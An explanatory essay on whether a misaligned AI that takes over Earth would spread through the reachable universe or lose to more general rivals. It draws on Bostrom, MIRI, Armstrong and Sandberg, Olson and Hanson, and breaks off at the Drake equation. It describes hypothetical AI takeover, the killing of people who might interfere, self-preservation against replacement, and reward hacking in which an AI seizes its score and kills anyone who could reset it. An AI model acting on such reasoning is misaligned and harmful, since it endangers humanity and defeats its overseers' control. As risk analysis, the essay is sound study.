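# Would a Misaligned AI Take Over the Reachable Universe, or Lose to More General Systems?

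## What is the "end of the lightcone" scenario, and what is the objection to it?

The "end of the lightcone" is an informal name for an imagined outcome of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in which a machine with the wrong goals takes control of Earth, spreads into space and turns all the matter and energy it can ever reach to its own use. "Lightcone" is a term from physics. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places that a light signal from it could reach, and only once the signal has had time to arrive. Those places and times form a cone on a diagram with time as the vertical axis. In the debate about AI, the lightcone is everything that events on Earth today could ever affect. Its "end" is the loss of all of this, including Earth and whatever people or their descendants might have built elsewhere.

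A common objection is that an AI with limited abilities, or with a goal as empty as making paperclips, would lose to more generally capable systems long before it filled the universe.

### How the scenario runs

The scenario starts with a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and humanity did not intend and would not endorse. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting a very large network of numbers until its behavior scores well, rather than by writing in its goals directly. *The Problem*, a 2025 overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this process tends to instill stand-ins for the intended goals, and cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced brains that crave sugar and fat. Those cravings tracked good nutrition until people learned to make junk food. An AI could likewise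 learn a goal that matches its makers' wishes in training but not elsewhere.

The orthogonality thesis is the standard reason for doubting that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice the mistake and correct it. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), defines it as the claim that, in principle, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could have a great deal of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, also describes a stronger form in *Orthogonality Thesis*. He imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humans make. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out how to make a great many. On the strong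 form, creating an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake likewise involves no difficulty beyond that of the task of making them.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, so an AI with a strange goal would not pursue it harmlessly. Bostrom lists these means as survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An AI that cares only about the digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to remove people who might interfere. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent uses. Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as this doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about.

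In the next step of the scenario, the misaligned AI takes control of Earth. It does this by using a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology or power large enough to take complete control. It then becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any rival from threatening its control. In principle, a world government or a friendly AI could also be a singleton.

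Bostrom expects a singleton to develop von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that land somewhere, build copies of themselves from local material and send those copies on. To start colonizing space, the singleton would only need to design and launch one working probe. Its territory would then grow as a rough sphere around Earth, at some fraction of the speed of light, until the expansion of the universe had carried everything else out of range. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build computers to plan better for the planet and defenses to protect it.

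### Losing the Earth and losing the rest

Human extinction and the loss of the lightcone could each happen without the other. An AI might kill everyone and then break down before leaving Earth, or it might take over other galaxies and leave some people alive.

The second possibility was disputed under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. The essay argues that a truly indifferent AI would destroy life on Earth as a side effect. The biosphere contains usable energy, and it would freeze anyway if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its light. A little extra energy early on would also mean faster probes, which could reach more galaxies before they recede for good. In reply, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked how much an AI would gain by killing humanity. He guessed something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources, so little that even a faint preference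 for keeping people alive could decide the matter. He put the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. Soares allowed that humanity might end up with a small future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he did not think this mattered much compared with who gets everything else. Another participant answered that most people care far more about whether they and their families die.

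So an estimate of the probability of human extinction is not an estimate of how far a misaligned AI would get afterwards, which is what the objection is about. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene forcefully and soon, but that figure covers only deaths on Earth.

### Two paperclip maximizers

Discussions of the scenario nearly always refer to the paperclip maximizer, the standard example of a very capable AI whose final goal is worthless to humans. People use two versions of this example.

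*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) contains an early published version of the scenario. A well-meaning team makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the machine's top goal ends up being to make paperclips. It transforms "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's later retellings, the fault lies in the instruction given to an AI that starts out managing an ordinary paperclip factory. Its owner is delighted with it until it becomes clever enough to see that controlling the planet would allow it to make far more paperclips.

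Yudkowsky has since given a different account, in which nobody asked for paperclips, according to the historical note in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong. The makers aim at some sensible goal, but the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to a human. A tiny molecular shape that happens to resemble a paperclip, a "squiggle", might satisfy that goal best. (A tiny shape is a natural guess because a goal that counts objects is easiest to satisfy with very small ones.) AI researchers call the factory mistake a failure of outer alignment, which means choosing the right goal, and the squiggle mistake a failure of inner alignment, which means getting the chosen goal into the machine. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic problem because developers cannot yet instill any precise goal, good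 or bad.

The squiggle maximizer is harder to dismiss as a competitor than the factory AI, which is easy to picture as an industrial controller that is good at one task and bad at everything else. The squiggle maximizer comes from a process that selected strongly for ability throughout and produced its goal as a by-product, so nothing in its history suggests that it would compete poorly.

### The objection

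The objection is that an AI with any lasting weakness will eventually lose to a more general system that lacks that weakness. An AI only has to beat humanity to destroy it, but to hold the lightcone it has to beat everything else that ever appears there, over billions of years.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay, develops one version of the objection. It grants that weird minds are possible, that intelligence does not bring human morality with it, and that a brittle, unreflective system with access to automated laboratories, hacking tools and money could do enormous damage. But it denies that a superintelligence would go on to fill the universe with junk, arguing that competition favors agents whose goals involve intelligence itself. Someone can therefore accept the objection and still expect a disaster on Earth.

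Bostrom's own argument is compatible with the objection. He forecasts unlimited expansion for a singleton, which by definition has no serious rivals. For agents that compete with others of similar power, Bostrom writes, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend", and a late starter may find that others have already taken everything. An advocate of the scenario has to explain how the AI becomes a singleton and stays one, rather than assume that it does.

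### Three meanings of "less capable"

The objection is persuasive partly because "less capable" has several meanings, and an argument that holds for one can seem to hold for all.

The objection looks most plausible when the AI that takes over has narrow skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was "only smart within one narrow domain", as Bostrom puts it. Today's chess programs play far better but are just as useless outside chess. They lack general capability, the ability to reach goals across many unfamiliar kinds of problem. An AI short of general capability could still be dangerous. The LessWrong wiki entry includes a variant in which society has already automated most of its work, and the first AI on the borderline of general intelligence takes over the rest using a trick in some fairly narrow domain. Such an AI could control the Earth but be badly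 equipped for anything beyond it.

A paperclip maximizer is assumed to be extremely good at getting what it wants. Its goal is worthless to people, but that doesn't make its engineering or strategy worse, so it takes a further argument to show that an AI with a pointless goal would be weak. The selection argument in the 2026 essay is one attempt. Another possible argument concerns the meaning of "intelligence". The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* that the usual case for AI risk uses the word in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control assumes general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, which is only the ability to fit means to ends. If general intelligence includes the ability to reason well about which ends are worth having, an AI with enough of it to escape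 control might not keep a foolish goal. The natural reply is that an AI needs only instrumental intelligence to take over. The same reply applies to contests between AIs, where a rival's better understanding of which goals are worth having helps it win only if it also leads to better probes, weapons or plans.

An AI might have broad skills and still have poor long-term judgment, misjudging itself, its opponents or the remote consequences of its plans. A comment under the 2026 essay describes an AI that is expert at turning living matter into paperclips but overrates its ability to train other systems to follow its goal. The commenter sees an early form of this in very capable models that badly manage their subagents, the helper systems to which they hand parts of a task. The commenter, who uses the phrase "end of lightcone", agrees that more generally capable models would in theory outcompete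 such an AI, but adds that its existence could lengthen the dangerous period on Earth. This fault might not show during a quick takeover, but it would matter a great deal to an AI whose probes were decades away and could not be recalled.

These weaknesses can occur separately. Evidence that specialized systems lose to general ones would make it less likely that an overgrown factory controller takes over, but it wouldn't apply to a generally capable squiggle maximizer.

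### Who the rivals could be

The objection also requires a competitor. The nearest candidates are other AIs of the same period, perhaps from a competing company or country and only months behind. Humans matter here mainly because they can build such AIs. Soares points out that this gives the first superintelligence a reason to act against people early. He and Christiano disagree about how long a contest between AIs would last. In the same exchange, Christiano thought such conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because moving a few days faster can win one side a much larger share of everything. Soares expects no long fights over resources, because he thinks it is easier than Christiano does for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage.

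An AI could also create its own rivals. Bostrom notes that another copy of an artificial mind costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, and that a superintelligence will lead to more advanced ones. Copies and successors are supposed to start with their maker's goal, but they can become competitors through value drift, an unintended change in a system's goals over time or from one version or copy to the next. Probes spread across space would have plenty of time to drift, because they could communicate no faster than light.

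The AI could also face civilizations from elsewhere and any machines they have built. Bostrom describes a sphere growing across much of the observable universe, provided that no intelligent life already occupies it. Such a civilization may have had a long head start, and an AI from Earth could not have sabotaged it early in its development.

These cases differ more in timing than in strength. Only an AI from the same period could stop the takeover itself. A drifting successor or an alien civilization would arrive after humanity had lost the Earth, and could change only who controls the rest of the reachable universe.

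### What each side has to show

In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered a challenge from Yudkowsky, who had set out the case for unfriendly AI as a list of statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. The list opens with orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Caplan (2016) agreed at once that AIs are not "automatically nice", which shows how much two opponents can share before they disagree. The same treatment helps here. Anyone who expects the end of the lightcone needs all of the following:

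1. Training can produce a highly capable AI with a goal people would reject. It is not enough that such a mind is possible in principle.
2. The goal gives the AI reason to gather resources without limit.
3. The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage on Earth.
4. It can then run an industry and build working probes without human help.
5. Its goal survives upgrades, copying and distance, or drifts only toward other goals that people would find worthless.
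6. No rival strong enough to stop it appears in time.

The objection attacks the last two claims, and sometimes the first. It has a chain of its own:

1. The AI has a weakness in its skills, goal or judgment that it cannot repair. This is less obvious than it sounds, since greater intelligence is one of the means that almost any goal recommends.
2. A rival without that weakness exists, or will exist, within reach.
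3. The weakness costs the AI more than its head start and its accumulated resources are worth.
4. The two meet while the AI can still lose.

Anyone who takes comfort from the objection needs a fifth claim, that the winner would be better for people than the loser.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* concedes most on the fourth claim. It allows that a system with a stupid goal might need to win only once, rather than stay competitive forever, if it can then bring about lock-in. Lock-in is a state in which one set of goals or institutions controls the future and nothing can displace it.

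## How far and how fast could an AI spread, and whom might it meet?

Bostrom's singleton needs only one working probe to begin spreading through space. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed estimate of how easily a civilization, human or alien, could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers can eventually do anything nature already does, and that machines can take over any task people perform. An AI that had eliminated humanity would depend on both assumptions from the start.

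### Collecting the energy

In the plan, machines first mine Mercury, turn the material into solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun, where they form a cloud known as a Dyson swarm. The collectors beam power back to the mines, which then produce more collectors. The plan needs this orbiting power supply because panels on the ground, even if they covered Mercury's whole sunlit side and wasted nothing, would take more than 300,000 years to gather the energy to lift the planet's material out of its own gravity.

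Armstrong and Sandberg start with one square kilometer of solar collectors. They assume that the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material from Mercury, and that half of the material is usable. Each batch takes five years to become working collectors. Because every batch helps to produce the next, Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its mass leaves in the last four.

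The five-year delay determines the pace. On the same figures, a collector takes about three days to generate the energy used to obtain its raw material, so an AI with faster factories could in theory move much faster.

### Mercury in four years?

A seed factory with a mass of 10^9 kg (a million tons) that doubled every month by digging up Mercury would reach the planet's mass in about four years. Mercury's mass is 3.3 × 10^23 kg, or 3.3 × 10^14 times the seed's, and 2^48 is about 2.8 × 10^14, so the factory would need roughly 48 doublings. The seed's size hardly matters, since one a thousand times smaller would need only ten more months.

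Energy would not prevent this. The last doubling would take a little over half a percent of the Sun's output, which a half-finished swarm could easily supply.

Mining is a much harder limit. In the last month the machines have to remove the remaining half of Mercury, which would be a ball about 1,900 kilometers in radius if the planet's density were uniform. Its surface would have to recede by more than 60 kilometers a day. Even on the 31-year schedule, it would have to recede by more than a kilometer a day near the end. Exponential growth assumes that every new machine finds something to dig, but machines can dig only at the planet's surface, which soon becomes crowded.

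Heat would also limit how fast machines could dismantle Mercury. If only 1% of the energy used to lift the material ended up as heat in the ground, and the machines could tolerate a surface at 1,000 kelvin (about 730°C), Mercury would need more than a century to radiate that heat away. The machines could reduce the problem by launching the rock while it is hot and refining it in orbit, but Armstrong and Sandberg also list cooling the core as a concern. Asteroids are easier to cool and mine because they have more surface for their mass, though the whole asteroid belt holds only about 1% as much material as Mercury.

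So the doubling would take four years if nothing slowed it. Dismantling the whole planet would probably take decades at least, and perhaps centuries. But an AI wouldn't need the whole planet to launch probes. A thousandth of a swarm is enough, as the next part shows, and a thousandth of Mercury is roughly its top kilometer. The seed factory would reach that mass after 38 doublings, or just over three years. In the final month the surface would recede by ten or twenty meters a day, which is extreme but not absurd.

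The monthly doubling is a guess. A self-copying probe that the engineer Robert Freitas designed in 1980 would have taken 500 years to reproduce, largely because it would have gathered fuel slowly. At that rate, 48 doublings would take 24,000 years instead of four. The difference would decide a race against another AI in the same solar system, but would barely change how many galaxies the AI could eventually reach.

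### Launching the probes and stopping them

A probe consists of a replicator, which lands and copies itself, and whatever is needed to deliver it. Armstrong and Sandberg give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They model it on the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, runs on sunlight and builds a large structure that makes more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tons, the mass of Freitas's replicator.

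A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun or a laser, gives the probe its speed. The probe therefore carries fuel only for stopping, but this fuel still makes up nearly all of its mass. The rocket equation for speeds near that of light is

Δv = c · tanh[(u/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, u measures how fast the rocket throws out its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are the masses before and after braking. The logarithm means that the starting mass grows exponentially with the speed. A fission rocket that stops a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light starts out at about 31 tons. To stop it from 99% of the speed of light, the rocket would have to outweigh Jupiter. Faster probes need better rockets, so each speed in the table comes with its own kind.

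| Launch speed | Rocket used for stopping | Probe mass | Farthest target (present distance) | Bright galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tons | 4.0 billion light-years | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tons | 7.6 billion light-years | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
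| 99% of light speed | Matter-antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion light-years | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that all of a finished swarm's power goes to the project. The six hours in the paper's title are for the fusion probes, which take the most energy to launch of the three types. With a thousandth of the swarm's power, launching them would take about 250 days.

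These figures include spare probes. At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so the plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy and expects at least one to survive. At the lower speeds, two probes per galaxy are enough.

The journeys take billions of years. On arrival, a replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds copies of itself and then a new swarm, and sends probes to the other stars in that galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a distant galaxy takes little more energy to reach than a near one, because the probe coasts for longer. The first launch can therefore aim at every reachable galaxy directly, instead of starting a frontier that advances in short hops from star to star, as earlier writers had imagined. Two or three generations of copying would cover all their stars.

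### Which assumptions carry the result

The plan tolerates large errors in some of its numbers. If the replicator weighs 500 tons rather than 30 grams, the launch takes thousands of years instead of hours, which is still very little compared with the flight. Less efficient collectors would lengthen the launch in proportion.

Two other numbers appear in exponents, and Armstrong and Sandberg name them as the weakest parts of the design. One is the efficiency of the rockets. They assume that a fission rocket achieves 90% of the theoretical yield, and if its exhaust were half as fast as they assume, the starting mass would rise about a millionfold. The other is the density of large dust grains between the galaxies. Ten times as many grains would raise the number of probes needed for each of the farthest targets from about 30 to around 10^15. They write that travel beyond our small group of galaxies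 would then become "problematic". Shields, slower probes or magnetic sails that brake against a galaxy's magnetic field might help, but they leave these out of the calculation.

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after a billion years in space. The paper shows that known physics appears to permit the expansion, but not that a particular AI could carry it out. An AI of narrow ability might fail at any of these steps.

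### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Even a perfect probe could not reach every galaxy, because the space between distant groups of galaxies is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. The gaps ahead of the probe keep growing as it travels, and eventually they grow faster than anything can cross them.

Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that under the standard model of cosmology, a light signal leaving Earth today can eventually reach only those galaxies now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord calls this sphere, which contains about 20 billion galaxies, the affectable universe. The observable universe extends to 46.4 billion light-years and includes galaxies we can see only by light that left them long ago. We could affect less than 5% of the galaxies in it.

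Astronomers often give the boundary as a redshift, a measure of how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light on its way to us. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts it at about 1.8 and notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed it. *A Map of the Universe*, the source of Armstrong and Sandberg's galaxy count, had put it at 1.69.

The reachable region is shrinking, and in about 150 billion years it will include only the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the relative loss at only about one part in five billion per year. An AI that spent a million years preparing would lose about 0.02% of what it could have reached, so it has little reason to rush the design of its probes unless it expects competition.

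These limits depend on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Heyl's *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel* expresses this dependence through w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. In the standard model, w is −1. If it were −1/3 or higher, the expansion would not accelerate and the limits would disappear. Ord warns that the standard model is not settled.

Later work has raised estimates of how far slower probes could reach. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. But a frontier of probes that refuel, or that stop and launch again, can keep a steady speed relative to nearby galaxies. At half the speed of light, such a frontier would eventually get about twice as far as a coasting probe, and so reach about eight times as many galaxies.

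### Olson's model of expanding civilizations

The discussion so far has assumed that only the AI is expanding. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson models a universe with many expanding civilizations. They appear at random places, and each grows as a sphere, like a bubble in boiling water. The main inputs are the speed of expansion, v, and a parameter, α, that sets how often these civilizations appear in a given volume of space. The model also allows for a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change to the matter there.

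If all civilizations expand at the same speed, the fraction of the universe that is still untouched at time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′]

Here f(t′), which is proportional to α, is the rate at which expanders appear at an earlier time t′, and V(t′,t) is the volume that one of them has filled by time t. The integral is the average number of expanders that would have reached a given place by time t if none blocked another. About 37% of space is still empty when that number is one, and 5% when it is three.

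The volume V grows with the cube of the speed, so in Olson's calculations fast expanders tend to dominate the universe even when slow ones appear far more often. An early start also helps, and Olson measures this advantage by comparing the final volumes of early and late civilizations.

In Olson's model, two expanding domains stop where they meet, and each keeps the space it has. This follows from the assumption that every expanding civilization has reached the limits of technology by the time it sends out its first probes, so no later arrival can be advanced enough to retake occupied space. That assumption rules out the contest that the objection relies on. A misaligned AI in this model misses out on territory only where another civilization got there first. Whether a more capable rival could push it back depends on how much greater ability helps an attacker against a defender.

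Olson includes an AI accident among the possible causes of expansion. His example is a self-improving AI with a crude goal, such as "maximize performance", that has no reason to stop expanding at the edge of its solar system or galaxy. Some of the civilizations that an AI from Earth met could have resulted from similar accidents elsewhere.

Olson's later paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2018), used the fact that nobody has occupied the Milky Way to limit how often expanders can appear. Olson ran 81 scenarios, with expansion speeds from 10% to 90% of the speed of light. In nearly all of them, an observer would have to look at least 250 million light-years away to see one civilization that fills a galaxy. In every scenario at 90% of the speed of light, the expected number of visible civilizations was below one, however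 far the observer looked.

An AI that saw no other civilizations could not rule out that one was approaching, because a fast-moving civilization arrives soon after the first light from its launch. If we ignore the expansion of space, probes launched from a billion light-years away at 90% of the speed of light arrive only about 110 million years after that light. At half the speed of light, they arrive a billion years after it.

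### "Grabby aliens"

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a simpler model that gives definite estimates of when a meeting would happen. In the model, a civilization is "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it controls, and lasts until another such civilization displaces it.

Their starting point is that humans seem to have appeared early. Advanced life may require several "hard steps", evolutionary changes so unlikely that each would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance that life has completed them all rises with the nth power of the time available. If n is six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Small stars can live many times longer than the Sun, so most advanced life should arise around them in the distant future.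 By this estimate, more than 99% of it should appear after today, unless n is below three and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Hanson and colleagues explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline. If grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours has to appear before then to find the space around it still empty.

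The model has three parameters. The history of life on Earth suggests a value of n between about 3 and 12, and the model uses 6 as its middle estimate. The present date indicates how often grabby civilizations appear, assuming humanity's arrival date is typical of theirs. The third parameter is the speed at which they expand. Slowly expanding civilizations would appear as huge patches in the sky, many of them wider than the full Moon. Astronomers see no such patches, so grabby civilizations probably expand at more than half the speed of light.

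With these values, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume. Our descendants, or an AI from Earth, would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

These estimates depend heavily on the observation that humanity seems to have appeared early in the universe's history, which could have other explanations. Planets around small stars may be bad places for life, because of stellar flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if almost no small stars can host life of any kind, including life that developed differently from ours. That is a reasonable reply, but nobody knows how many kinds of life are possible.

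Another weakness of the speed estimate is that it assumes we would notice an occupied region. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry in space may give off very little we could detect. In that case, seeing no frontier would be weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues accept that if expansion changes occupied regions only subtly, we cannot infer its speed from today's observations, though most of their model would still apply.

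### How much of the lightcone is at stake?

If the grabby aliens model is right, the phrase "end of the lightcone" greatly overstates how much a misaligned AI from Earth could take. At the model's density of galaxies, even 30 million galaxies are less than a thousandth of Ord's affectable universe, and the lower figure of 100,000 is about three millionths of it.

Soares reached a similar number less formally. Influenced by Hanson's earlier arguments, he guessed that the region whose fate depends on Earth is a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light-years, or a little over three millionths of the affectable universe by volume. He still thinks that is a lot to lose, because nobody else would arrive to use those stars for a very long time. He also guessed that about a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so an AI from Earth might meet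 another species' misaligned AI at its border.

In a reply quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Ord instead says he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe. If so, an AI that took over Earth could eventually have the whole affectable universe, and its only possible rivals would also come from Earth.

Riché estimates in *Other civilizations would recover 84+% of our cosmic resources* that if nothing from Earth ever expanded, other civilizations would take 84% of humanity's potential share of resources, or 64% on more conservative figures. The 64% figure draws on an earlier calculation in which a civilization expanding from Earth gets about 5% of the resources within its reach, and 36% of that share would go unclaimed if it didn't expand.

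The 84% depends on a view about how to make decisions, in which your choice counts partly as evidence of what exact copies of you, elsewhere in a very large universe, are choosing. Up to a point, worlds with more civilizations contain more of these copies, so the calculation gives crowded worlds more weight. Someone who counts only the direct effects of their own actions has the most influence in worlds where Earth is alone and can claim everything. Riché finds that, for that person, the claim that others would take most of our share is mostly incorrect. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about how crowded the universe is.

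The presence of other civilizations affects what would be lost to a misaligned AI from Earth. In a crowded universe, other civilizations would have settled most of the territory the AI takes, whereas in an empty one, only people or their descendants could have used it.

### Does advanced life expand at all?

All of these models assume that at least some civilizations expand for as long as they can. Hanson and colleagues defend this by pointing out that species, cultures and organizations on Earth have tended to spread into new territory when it offered resources, and that selection favors the ones that do, whatever their members want. But selection needs many rounds of settlement for the keener settlers to outbreed the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches involve only two or three rounds, so selection would have much less effect.

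Some writers expect advanced civilizations to turn inward and lose interest in distant resources. The usual reply is that a single exception is enough for expansion to occur. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that every group within every civilization would have to prefer staying home or be stopped from leaving. Some groups might want to explore, and others might want to escape a government. A government that wanted to prevent escapes might have to send probes everywhere first.

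One exception isn't quite enough to support the numerical estimates, though. Olson's 2018 estimates assume that about one in ten civilizations that fill their own galaxy go on to others, and he says the estimates would need revision if the figure were one in a thousand. He defends the higher figure by arguing that such a civilization has already shown that it can expand and wants to. This is convincing for civilizations that have filled a galaxy, but it gives no reason to think that many get that far.

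An objection from the 1980s holds that sensible makers would never build self-copying probes, because the probes might reproduce until they had consumed everything, including what their makers wanted to keep. Olson replies that this is a reason to avoid giving probes bad instructions, and that copying errors seem to present no fundamental barrier. The objection is even weaker against an AI accident, because it assumes that someone sensible decides whether to build the probes.

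There may also be a technical barrier that nobody has found yet. Perhaps no machine can repair itself for a billion years, or the dust between galaxies is thicker than astronomers believe. Armstrong and Sandberg consider a universal barrier unlikely, since it would have to stop every technology that any species could invent.

The argument from variety does not carry over to a misaligned AI that has become a singleton, because it has no dissenting groups and nobody trying to escape, as long as its copies stay loyal. Whether it expands then depends on its goal. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it has an obvious reason to expand. If its goal could be satisfied on one planet, its main reasons would be to protect itself from local disasters and to occupy nearby galaxies before someone else did. These motives are weaker, but expansion would also take very little energy, only a few hours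 of the Sun's output on the most optimistic figures.

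## Could an AI destroy humanity yet be unable to spread?

Killing everyone and running an industry take different skills. An engineered pathogen might wipe out humanity, but the AI that released it would then have to replace the workers who had kept its computers running. So an AI may be capable enough to kill everyone but not to keep itself running, let alone launch probes to other galaxies.

### Running a world without people

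An AI on its own would first need power. Coal and gas plants stop when fuel deliveries stop, and a large grid with nobody to balance it or repair its lines would probably fail within days or weeks. Solar farms would last longer, and an AI that prepared well could keep some of its computers running on solar power for years.

Chips would be a harder problem. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds them with parts from thousands of suppliers. Even a large stockpile of chips would eventually run out. If one chip in ten failed each year, a stock of a million would be down to its last chip after about 130 years, and a stock of ten million would last only about 22 years longer.

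The AI would also need robots that could do the work of electricians, miners and machinists, and repair one another. It would need new science to find substitutes for materials and methods it couldn't reproduce. Some industrial know-how is unwritten and would die with the people who have it.

Spreading through space is harder still. On Earth, the AI's factories could cover whole continents, but a probe has to carry everything it needs to rebuild that industry from bare rock, and it has to work after a journey of billions of years. An AI could therefore last indefinitely on Earth and never leave the solar system.

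Nearly any goal would give an AI a reason to survive, so an AI that understood its dependence on people would keep them alive at least until robots could run the power stations. It would destroy itself along with humanity only if it overlooked this dependence, didn't care about it, or was in a hurry. Even a clever AI might be in a hurry if it expected its makers to replace it next month with a model that had different goals, because a 5% chance of surviving alone could look better than none.

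### Bostrom's threshold

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposes a threshold for the abilities needed to expand through the universe, which he calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a set of abilities exceeds the threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" here means patient and alert to existential risks, and a singleton has no opponents.

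Bostrom thinks the threshold for spreading is low. Human-level intelligence would be enough, and so would some narrower sets of skills, because an AI could use one skill to gain others. An AI that was good at AI research, for example, could give itself better social skills. A patient agent without rivals could also manage with less brilliance. It could try a thousand bad designs before finding a good one, since even a very long delay would put almost none of the galaxies beyond its reach.

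The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in the size and complexity of the brain gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection is stronger against the prediction of an AI takeover than against Bostrom's threshold, which assumes that the AI's opponents are already gone and sets no time limit.

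A more serious difficulty is that an AI has to survive long enough to benefit from patience. It could spend ten thousand years on rocket design if it could keep replacing its hardware, but if its chips last only a century, it has to learn to make new ones before they fail. Humanity doesn't have this problem, because people can produce more people without a factory. So even if human intelligence is enough for a patient humanity to spread through space, it may not be enough for an AI that has just killed the people who made its hardware. The AI would first have to build an industry on Earth that can renew itself. Bostrom's case for a low threshold is convincing only after that point.

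### AIs that would stop at Earth

Some AIs would fail to spread because they killed people without any plan for afterwards. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett, 2024) describes one way this could happen. Competing groups build AI into weapons and real-time defense decisions well before it becomes superintelligent, and rapid escalation leads to a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines.

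In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant imagined an AI that could only place buy and sell orders, but did so well enough to acquire a very large share of the world's assets. It could wreck the economy, yet its skills would be useless for running a power station. Another participant was more worried about an AI that ran a shipping conglomerate, because it would know how to act in the physical world.

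An AI might also care only about its reward signal, the score it was trained to raise. It might then seize the computer that records the score, set the number to its maximum, and kill anyone who could change it back.

A reward-seeking AI would reliably stay in the solar system only if it gave little or no weight to the distant future. If it cares only about the score for its current task, it has no reason to plan beyond that task. If it discounts future reward by 1% a year, reward a thousand years away is worth about 0.004% as much as reward today, so it might fortify the solar system but would ignore galaxies that take a billion years to reach. An AI that counts every year equally wants its score to stay high for as long as possible, so it has reason to gather distant matter for defense and for energy after the Sun dies. If the score has no upper limit, it may also want more memory to store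 a larger number.

An AI with ordinary ambitions could also be unable to carry out a long plan. It would need years to build a self-sufficient industry, with nobody left to correct its mistakes. It could try to improve itself, but it would have to become competent before its hardware failed. If it didn't, neither people nor any AI would spread through the reachable universe.

### Evidence from the empty sky

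Astronomers have searched for signs of other technological civilizations for about 60 years and found none. One possible explanation is a "great filter", an obstacle that stops almost all life from becoming an advanced, lasting civilization. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI is this filter. In his account, AI develops much faster than space travel, so civilizations are destroyed by AI before they can settle other planets.

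He tests the idea with the Drake equation, a standard way to estimate how many civilizations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R\* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

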